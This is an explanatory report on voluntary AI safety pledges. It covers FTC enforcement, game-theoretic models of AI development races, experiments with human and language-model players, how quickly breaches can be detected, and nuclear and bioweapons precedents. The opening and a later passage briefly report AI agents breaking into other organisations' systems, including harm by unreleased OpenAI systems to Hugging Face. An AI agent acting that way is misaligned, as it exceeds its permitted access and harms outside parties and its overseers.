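Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September 2026, the day after AI companies signed the White House accord. The investigation covers possible unfair or deceptive acts and can end in civil penalties, ABC News reported. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van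 a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October but had taken no formal action against either company by 4 November.

The investigation mainly concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, and officials haven't publicly tied it to a broken pledge. But it could extend to one, because the law on deceptive practices also covers misleading the public about what a product can do, as The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* explains. In an earlier inquiry, the FTC asked OpenAI for all its public statements about its products' capabilities and risks, according to *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

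Privacy promises are a precedent. Facebook voluntarily promised its users control over their data, but in 2011 the FTC accused it of deceiving them by breaking that promise, and the company accepted an order to stop. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order. The FTC can seldom fine a company for a first deception, so it usually has to obtain an order first and then seek a fine if the company violates it.

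Deception law has a large gap when applied to an AI agreement. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A promise to test products before release may qualify, but it is harder to argue that customers chose a chatbot because its maker had promised to train the next one more slowly. A company can also avoid misleading anyone by openly withdrawing its promise before it starts racing. The law therefore mostly penalises secret breaches. That would still help the other parties, because a rival that races openly gives them time to respond.

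To win a negligence claim, someone injured by an AI system would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which courts often judge by what similar companies do. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that existing law already covers careless AI development. Wildeford connects negligence to voluntary commitments. If most developers promise and carry out a certain safety test, a developer that skips it looks careless, even if it never signed anything. Anthropic has told investors that it could face lawsuits over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

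The same reasoning gives some protection to companies that all abandon a precaution together, because it is then no longer common practice, but a court could still hold them liable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time. But a negligence claim comes only after the damage, and the worst disasters people fear from AI might leave nobody alive to bring one.

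Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their risks, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements that mattered to their decision to buy. This makes it risky for a company to claim restraint that isn't happening, but doesn't oblige it to show restraint. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's share filing describe risks, including the risk that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. After that warning, shareholders could hardly claim that the company had guaranteed those measures would be ready in time. An honest prospectus also has to describe the company's incentives to race, even if the company has promised not to. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses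 AI to improve its own AI.

The FTC might use the accord as a standard for judging companies. The Cato Institute commentary welcomes this as a way to give self-regulation some force, but objects that the text sets no limits on what the government may do to a company that falls short. The government could therefore impose a large penalty, or waive it for a company it favours. The Indian Express reported that Trump said he would "only encourage AI" and that law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to". An administration that wants American companies to win is unlikely to punish one of them for moving too fast. Chinese developers that sell little in the United States have almost nothing to fear from American consumer law, so even strict enforcement would affect them far less than their American competitors.

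### A model of AI pledges backed by punishment

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) built an early model of what promises can do in an AI race if developers are punished for breaking them. Two developers compete for a prize worth 10,000, which takes 100 steps of careful work to reach. Careful development costs 1 per step and moves at a speed of 1. Careless development costs nothing and, in their main example, moves at a speed of 1.5, but a careless winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

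If the risk of disaster is 50%, two careful developers each average 51 points per step and two careless ones 38.5. A careless developer facing a careful one averages about 76, and the careful one gets less than 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The conflict disappears below a risk of about 33%, where carelessness is better for both, and above about 78%, where careful conduct prevails without any help. These limits depend on the careless developer's speed, set here at 1.5. Developers in the model tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than work out a best reply, and the model tracks which kind of conduct spreads.

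Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one then cheats, the other can slow it down by giving up some of its own speed. The most successful strategy across much of the range between 33% and 78% is to offer to commit, keep the commitment, punish a partner that breaks it, and develop carelessly against anyone who refuses to commit. Developers who refuse therefore gain no advantage over those who commit.

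This works best when punishment slows the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little. In one case the punisher loses 0.3 of its speed and the cheat loses 1, falling from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful developer. If the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, some developers that sign and then cheat survive. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing, and a milder penalty again gives weaker results.

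Han and colleagues compared this with punishing all careless developers, whether or not they had promised anything. Blanket punishment also suppressed carelessness when risk was low, which is treated as useful innovation in the model. Voluntary commitments avoided this because developers that had made no promise could take risks without being punished. The scheme's main attraction is that regulators then wouldn't need to know the true risk in advance.

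The punishment in the model is much stronger than retaliation between real rivals. If B responds to a breach by racing, it stops A from getting further ahead but doesn't slow A down. To match the model, B would need something like control over A's supply of chips or cloud computing, and would have to use it before A finished. The model also assumes that the careful developer can see the cheating, and that a disaster takes away the careless winner's prize but harms no one else. If a disaster would also harm the careful developer, that developer has a stronger reason to prevent the breach, and the cheat no longer has to fear losing to a safe rival, so the payoffs of the race would need re-examining.

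## Is restraint in the racers' own interest? What models of the AI race say

A pledge can restrain rivals only if each would keep it once the others did. Asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so". Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) took this as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did, which would make the race a stag hunt. But a company with prisoner's dilemma payoffs might well say the same in public. Researchers have therefore tried to work out the payoffs from what they think drives the race, mainly profit, danger and the advantage of being first.

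### Races with a single move

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post of August 2026, models the race with three numbers. Let *W* be what a developer gains by building superintelligence first and safely, *D* what it loses in a disaster, and *x* the probability that building it ends in disaster. If nobody builds, each developer gets 0. If developer A breaks a joint pause with developer B and builds alone, A gets (1 − *x*)*W* − *xD* on average. This is negative once *x* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), and restraint is then the best reply to restraint. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the risk exceeds 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A's fear of losing to B doesn't affect the threshold, because A can lose only if B builds.

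The result depends heavily on how much the people in charge want to win. One reader of the post pointed out that superintelligence might save a leader from ageing and death, and such a leader might value winning almost as much as they fear disaster. The threshold would then be close to 50%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. In its model, a player that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, so its expected loss from one is the same whether it waits or deploys. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting preserves the peace, so the worse a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait. The model's reasoning is right for a developer whose rival will deploy regardless. If the rival would wait too, waiting does reduce the risk, and the size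 of the disaster matters.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model in which each team gets ahead by cutting safety, and only the winner's safety level matters. In one case, no team knows its own skill, and dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the whole difference in skill between the best and worst possible teams. If each team then thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If there are two teams and each thinks a rival's success is only half as bad as a disaster, the risk falls to zero. So even in this model, racers sometimes choose full safety out of self-interest.

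In all three models, each side moves once. Real developers can speed up, slow down and react to each other, which gives them more reason to try restraint.

### Two firms and a rising safety line

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race of this kind. At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to develop their capabilities, from zero (a pause) to full speed. A safety line marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed rate, slower than full-speed development.

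The danger to both firms depends on the capability of the more advanced one. While that capability is at or below the line, there is no risk. Above the line, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk grows or stays the same as capability moves further above the line. A firm that pauses above the line remains in danger until safety catches up. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but if both advance equally, both earn more.

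When the firms *pace*, they advance exactly as fast as the safety line. To compare pacing with racing, Fudenberg and Koh define the *effective hazard* as the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety line worth as much as it is under the actual danger, which may rise.

Their worked example doesn't fix the unit of time, so suppose one unit is ten years. Full-speed development then raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits by 30% a year. Suppose also that the risk is 9% a year anywhere above the line, so the effective hazard is 9%.

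If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 − 10 = 10% a year. If both pace at half speed, profits grow by 5% and there is no risk. The two outcomes are worth

pacing: 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4.00

racing: 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09) = 3.45

in years of current profits. Racing adds 5 points of growth and 9 points of risk, so both firms prefer to pace. At any effective hazard below 5%, both would prefer to race.

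The other boundary is an effective hazard of 10%. Above it, a firm that is ahead and on the safety line gains by slowing to the line's pace, even if its rival always races. Slowing lowers the firm's own profit growth by 10 percentage points, but it removes all the danger until the rival catches up, because the danger depends only on the leader's capability.

| Effective hazard in the example | Equilibrium | What a pledge to pace can add |
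|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only | Nothing, because both firms prefer to race |
| 5% to 10% | Racing and pacing | It can move the firms from racing to pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only | Little, because a leader would slow down anyway |

In general, if safety advances at a fraction *g* of full speed, the lower boundary is (1 − *g*) times the growth in profits when both firms race, and the upper boundary is (1 − *g*) times the growth a firm gets from its own full-speed development. In the "pacing only" case, Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing in every situation is not an equilibrium, but this doesn't rule out every path that includes some racing.

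The middle region works like a stag hunt. Suppose one firm is on the safety line, a year of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the pace of the line, the rival draws level after two years. The leader's profits are worth 3.70 if the rival then slows to that pace too, and 3.40 if the rival keeps racing and the leader starts racing again. They would have been worth 3.45 if the leader had raced throughout. The leader should slow down if it expects the rival to join in, and a believable pledge could give it reason to expect this. In this example, a one-in-six chance that the rival joins in is enough, far below the 2/3 needed in the earlier stag hunt, because the leader loses little before it can change course.

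In this example, a threat to race forever after any breach doesn't make pacing possible at lower levels of risk, because permanent pacing can be sustained only if both firms prefer it to permanent racing. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so racing at low risk may be worse for everyone else than it is for them. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about other people's losses.

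Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms that keep to the safety line then give up less growth. If safety advanced at 60% of full speed instead of 50%, the boundaries would fall to 4% and 8%, and with a 9% hazard the firms would be in the pacing-only region. If it advanced at less than 10% of full speed, the same hazard would leave them in the racing-only region. But when the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the line, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to full speed.

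Patience also helps, but only if the danger grows during the race, because patient firms give more weight to later dangers. The danger does grow in Fudenberg and Koh's own version of the example, where the effective hazard is 9% at the start of the race. Lowering the discount rate from 30% to 20% raises that hazard to about 11%, which is enough to move the firms into the pacing-only region.

A pledge can also come too late. If two evenly matched firms are already above the line, they would have to pause until safety caught up, with no growth and still in danger. With a constant 9% risk, they prefer pausing to racing only if the wait is shorter than about 15 months. If it is longer, each would rather keep racing, although both would have gained from pacing earlier.

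### Three labs and one prize

The economist Gan (2026) is much more pessimistic about pledges in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable throughout the takeoff. Safety knowledge builds up with time, so a slower takeoff is usually safer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

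The labs also compete for a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5, but doesn't guarantee it.

Gan asks how much an extra month must improve safety for slowing down to be worthwhile. He measures safety by the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the takeoff. If a common rule slows all three labs, each lab's chance of winning the prize stays the same. The only loss comes from waiting a month longer for the payoff, which Gan puts at 0.25%, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.25%.

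A lab that slows down alone loses the same 0.25%, plus another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It removes only a third of the danger that all three labs would remove together. A lab would therefore slow down alone only if the joint delay were worth at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

A voluntary pledge to adopt the common pace would therefore not hold, because each lab would want to cheat even if it were certain that the others would not. At that pace, a month's delay by all three labs reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.25%. A lab that secretly arrives a month earlier adds a third of that, about 0.08%, to the hazard and gains 2.75%.

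| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Best common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one lab adopted the 0.06% share alone, the other two would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 57%. The risk also rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. In their model, firms in a large enough market race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

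Gan applied his model to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. If its audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, because the labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster. The same increase would bring the risk down to about 4% under a common rule. Publishing every capability finding immediately and in full would also remove the incentive to race, since no lab could get ahead. Real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

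None of these numbers is a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose the 18 months and the 75% by judgement for a worked example. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, that the prize makes up half of the labs' total value, and that computing power doubles every six months. He then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. The 8.3% therefore follows partly from that assumed speed, while the 69 months and the 6% are results of the model.

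If Gan starts from a 25% risk at full speed, the racing lab's requirement falls from 8.3% a month to 1.7%, and the best common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. A pledge would still fail, because 1.7% is almost seven times the requirement under a common rule. Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, no strength of contest makes the labs race at exactly the assumed speed, because they would go faster even without a prize.

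### Why the two models disagree

The main reason is that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other and can change speed at any moment, while each lab in Gan's model picks a research share once and keeps it. A lab that cheats in Gan's model gets its full head start because its rivals never respond.

The earlier example shows the effect of this assumption. Suppose Fudenberg and Koh's two firms start level on the safety line and must choose once between pacing forever and racing forever. If A races while B paces, A's profits grow by 20 − 5 = 15% a year at a 9% risk, and are worth 1/(0.30 − 0.15 + 0.09) = 4.17. If A paces while B races, its profits don't grow and are worth 1/(0.30 + 0.09) = 2.56.

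| A's profits, in years of current profits | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4.00 | 2.56 |
| **A races** | 4.17 | 3.45 |

Racing is now better whatever B does, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, even though the profits and the danger haven't changed. If the risk is constant, this happens throughout the middle region. A pledge can change the outcome in that region only because each firm knows the other will react if it races.

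If the labs in Gan's model immediately matched any increase in speed, a lab that sped up would gain no lead and would add to the danger from all three labs. The improvement it required from a month's delay would then fall from 8.3% to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.

Neither assumption fits real companies well. OpenAI stopped and restarted training within 11 days, so it is too rigid to assume that a share of computing power stays fixed for 18 months. Gan says that changing strategies and visible leads could alter his results. But companies don't see each other's progress as it happens, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide what their unreleased models can do.

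The models also differ in how the race ends. In Gan's model, the labs compete for a prize that one of them wins, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep competing and can still punish a rival that has pulled ahead. If the first company to build superintelligence could shut out everyone else, Gan's model would better describe the last months of the race, even if the companies had reacted to each other until then.

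### How people and language models play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game online in pairs and could respond to each other. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Choosing it half the time halved that risk.

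At the 90% level, two players who are always unsafe can expect only about 7 points each, compared with 59 if both stay safe. Yet a player whose rival is certain to stay safe does best by being unsafe a little of the time. In a nine-round race, one unsafe round wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of losing everything, for an expected score of about 99 points. As in the two economic models, safety is stable only if the rival would respond to an unsafe move. A rival that copied the move in the next round would catch up.

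Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who generally dislike risk would make fewer unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The other player's last move mattered more. If both players were level and had been safe, an unsafe move by one nearly doubled the odds that the other would be unsafe next. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence was weaker. Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

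*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) also describes a model in which players gradually copy more successful strategies. At its main setting, the model predicts unsafe choices 98% of the time at the 60% level and only 2% of the time at the 90% level. People's choices did not change this abruptly, and the model fitted them best when it included a lot of random behaviour. If companies and governments are at all similar, the boundaries between the regions will be much less sharp in practice than in the models, and some racers will keep racing when restraint would be in their interest.

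The experiment didn't test agreements. The players could not talk or make promises, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, while Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. One OpenAI model came close, at 54%, but similar averages hid differences in behaviour. People responded mainly to the other player's last move, whereas some models reacted more to the stated risk or to the gap between the players. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

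Some models may not have followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A simulated race between language models is therefore weak evidence of whether human leaders would keep a pledge, even when its average result resembles that of human players.

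### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be how companies react when a rival changes speed. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay could provide it, if outsiders can see how much computing power the other companies used for capability research before and after. If those companies slowed down too, the race would look more like Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. If they carried on or sped up, that would favour Gan's model, although one short delay might be too small to provoke a reaction.

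The value of a head start is probably the easiest quantity to estimate. Researchers could compare release dates with later market shares to check Gan's assumption that a year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. Anthropic has disclosed that models less than six months old earned most of its revenue, which suggests that new models are very valuable but that a lead may not last long. A company has less reason to break an agreement for a short-lived lead than for a permanent one.

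It is harder to measure how much a month's delay improves safety. Developers could hold a model's capabilities fixed, spend extra months on safety work, and let outside evaluators test whether its dangerous failures became rarer. This would help show how fast the safety line is rising. It would not give the probability of a catastrophe, for which there are only judgements. Gan cites estimates of 75% and 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, though these don't all refer to the same event or period. This range is wide enough to put the race in any of the three regions.

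Researchers could at least test the pledge itself in an experiment that repeats Domingos and Han's race with a disaster that hits both players. They could let half the pairs exchange promises and vary whether players see each other's moves. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, promises should help most at intermediate levels of risk, and only when players can see and respond to each other's moves.

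## Can a breach be seen in time?

Retaliation and public anger deter cheating only if someone discovers it early enough to make it unprofitable. The earlier calculation, in which restraint required a discount factor of at least 1/2, assumed that B notices a breach after one round. An AI company can keep a new model to itself for months, so its rivals may take much longer to notice a breach.

### The longest lag that restraint can survive

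Suppose A starts racing and B needs *L* rounds to notice and respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 5 instead of 3 in each of those rounds and 1 instead of 3 in every round after them. In present value,

A gains 2 + 2*d* + … + 2*d*ᴸ⁻¹ = 2(1 − *d*ᴸ)/(1 − *d*)

A loses 2*d*ᴸ + 2*d*ᴸ⁺¹ + … = 2*d*ᴸ/(1 − *d*).

The loss is at least as large as the gain when *d*ᴸ ≥ 1/2. If *d* is 0.9, *d*ᴸ is 0.53 at a lag of six rounds and 0.48 at seven, so restraint fails once the lag reaches seven rounds. If *d* is 0.8, it fails at four.

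B can deter A even if it detects racing only some of the time. Suppose B has some chance of finding out before the next round each time A races. With a *d* of 0.9, endless retaliation lowers A's payoff by 18 in present value, while racing for one round raises it by 2, so a one-in-nine chance of discovery is enough to deter A. At that chance, B would take nine rounds on average to catch A if A kept racing, which is longer than the six rounds that restraint can withstand when the delay is fixed. Random discovery deters better because A can't count on more than one profitable round.

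Discovering a breach quickly helps little if B then takes months to respond, since *L* includes both delays. This mattered when the nuclear powers stopped testing their weapons in 1958.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. Both went ahead with their planned tests. That summer, scientists from the two blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that a worldwide network of about 170 land stations and ten ships could identify most underground explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some ambiguous tremors.

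In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union, which had since resumed testing, set off two more bombs on 1 and 3 November, and the United States detected both. Eisenhower said these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue to refrain from testing for the time being. None of the three governments is known to have tested another weapon for almost three years, although they never signed a common text.

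The talks stalled over small underground explosions. In January 1959 American negotiators presented data from their latest underground tests, which suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet scientists disputed these findings, and a joint technical group broke up in December without agreeing. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, which the Soviet government saw as a cover for spying.

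On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the American pledge not to test nuclear weapons would lapse at the end of the year. The United States would then consider itself free to test, but would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. Meanwhile, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory secretly ran dozens of experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. The American government had decided that these did not count as tests. No foreign sensor could have detected them, and outsiders learned the details only decades later.

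France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. Soviet officials complained that one member of NATO was testing while its allies claimed not to be.

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, that it would resume nuclear testing, and set off the first bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told weapons scientists of the decision in July. Western governments detected the big explosions almost at once, but they had little warning from the preparations. The United States tested underground on 15 September but didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962,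 almost eight months after the Soviet series began, partly because it had to prepare. President John F. Kennedy said that spring the country should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could check for tests in those places with its own instruments. They left out underground tests because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union had offered no more than three. After the treaty, both superpowers tested only underground, but they carried out more tests than they had before it.

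The moratorium is good evidence that rivals can keep an unwritten limit for years when a large breach would be obvious. The treaty's limits also suggest that detection mattered, because the governments banned only the tests they could observe from outside and continued the rest. But the moratorium began when each side had new test results to study, so they gave up less by stopping than they would have a year earlier. Certain detection also did not deter the Soviet Union, which announced its own breach in 1961.

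It is also hard to know whether the Soviet Union would have cheated if it had had a reliable way to do so. The list of tests that Russia later published contains none between November 1958 and September 1961, so the secret underground tests that worried the Americans apparently never took place. However, the Soviet Union did not carry out its first underground test until October 1961, and may not have been ready to do so earlier.

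### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a formal treaty, but it gives its members no way to check that the others are complying. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, which can use the same equipment as weapons work. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States gave up little by joining, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers doubted that a nuclear power needed them.

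The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox weapons. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States had no good way to show that it was complying.

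In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government publicly accused the Soviet Union in March 1980 but couldn't prove its case. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for Nixon's decision, at first found the Soviet account plausible. He changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed, when he led a team that interviewed victims' families there. In 1994 the team reported in the journal *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

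The West got its first detailed account of Biopreparat in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the convention and ordered it to end. He also acknowledged that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

Pasechnik defected 14 years after the convention took effect. If one round is a year, a penalty that comes after a lag of 14 rounds deters a breach only if *d* is at least 0.95, which means the government must be very patient. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate.

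The case does not prove that an agreement without inspections is worthless, although it is often taken to. Inspectors might have missed the programme. When American and British experts toured Biopreparat sites in January 1991 with Pasechnik's account to guide them, their hosts still denied that the work was military. Faster detection might not have brought retaliation, since the United States neither left the convention nor restarted its own weapons programme after making its accusation in 1980. Few other large violations have come to light, although without inspections nobody can be sure how many there were.

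Governments spent more than six years negotiating inspection rules to add to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its defence laboratories and drug companies. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this conflict is common, because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal too much about the other.

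### Models hidden until release

If an AI company broke a promise to slow down, the breach would be harder to detect than a nuclear test, and more like Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons programme. Rivals see the models a company releases, which may be months behind the ones it has built, as they were when Anthropic held back Mythos.

Fudenberg and Koh extended their model of two racing firms to include delayed detection. Each firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time until the firm deploys it, and it brings in profit or creates danger only after deployment. If both firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race, it builds up a lead before its rival finds out and starts racing too, and it never loses that lead.

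If the danger is low, the firms race no matter how short the lag is, and if it is high enough, pacing can last with any lag. In between, pacing can last only up to a certain lag. The table applies their formula to the growth, safety and discount rates from the earlier example.

| Risk of disaster above the safety line | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
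| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

An agreement can tolerate a longer lag in detecting a breach when the risk is higher, because the cheat is exposed to the danger too. Near the lower boundary, a delay like the four months with Mythos would use up most of the time available. These limits also depend on the pace of the race. If growth, danger and discounting were all ten times as fast, six years would shrink to about seven months and five months to about two weeks.

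The model leaves out two features of hidden AI systems. Companies use unreleased systems to help build the next ones, so secrecy can bring a bigger advantage than it does in the model. Unreleased systems can also do harm, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face, which gives companies a reason not to race in secret. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

Slow news can also keep a race going when both firms would like to stop. In an earlier model where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh found that if each firm gets only very noisy information about its rival, news that one has stopped can arrive too late for the other to follow. The model then has equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the information is precise enough, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second and waits for confirmation that its rival has stopped.

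### How long a verified pause can last

A detection lag that is short enough when a pause begins may be too long a year later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader and makes most of its progress by learning from the leader's work. Because this gets harder as the gap narrows, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

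Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. A programme that starts two years into the pause would need less than six months to catch up.

Inspections can deter cheating even if they aren't certain to find the programme within that time. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and the other side starts racing again. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%.

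| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Average months to a discovery, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 |

Faster inspections cost more. In this example, each country would rather race than pay for a system that finds a cheat in less than 18 months on average, so the agreement can last for only 18.9 months. The limit falls to 10.9 months if the injured country needs two months to restart its own programme, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The countries can also agree to do equally thorough safety research, which makes the pause more valuable to both and extends the limit to 25.5 months.

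Closely matched rivals have less time to detect a breach. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for any agreement to work at the original monitoring cost. This is discouraging for agreements between American AI companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. The result also depends on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. A 32% chance of discovery removes the incentive to cheat, but it gives little protection against a country that cheats anyway, which would escape discovery about two times in three.

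Faster inspections don't help if the side that catches a breach is afraid to respond. When Gan replaced the illustrative risks with an 80% chance of catastrophe from racing, the leader at first preferred to stay paused even after catching the other side cheating. Its threat to restart became credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement could then last only until month 10.4.

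The reasoning behind the limit is more persuasive than its date, because it depends on little more than computing power continuing to grow. If the countries froze their stock of AI chips as well as pausing research, a secret programme would gain nothing by starting later, and the time available to catch it would stop shrinking. But the chips also serve paying customers, so a freeze would cost far more than a pause in research.

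### Evaluators inside the companies

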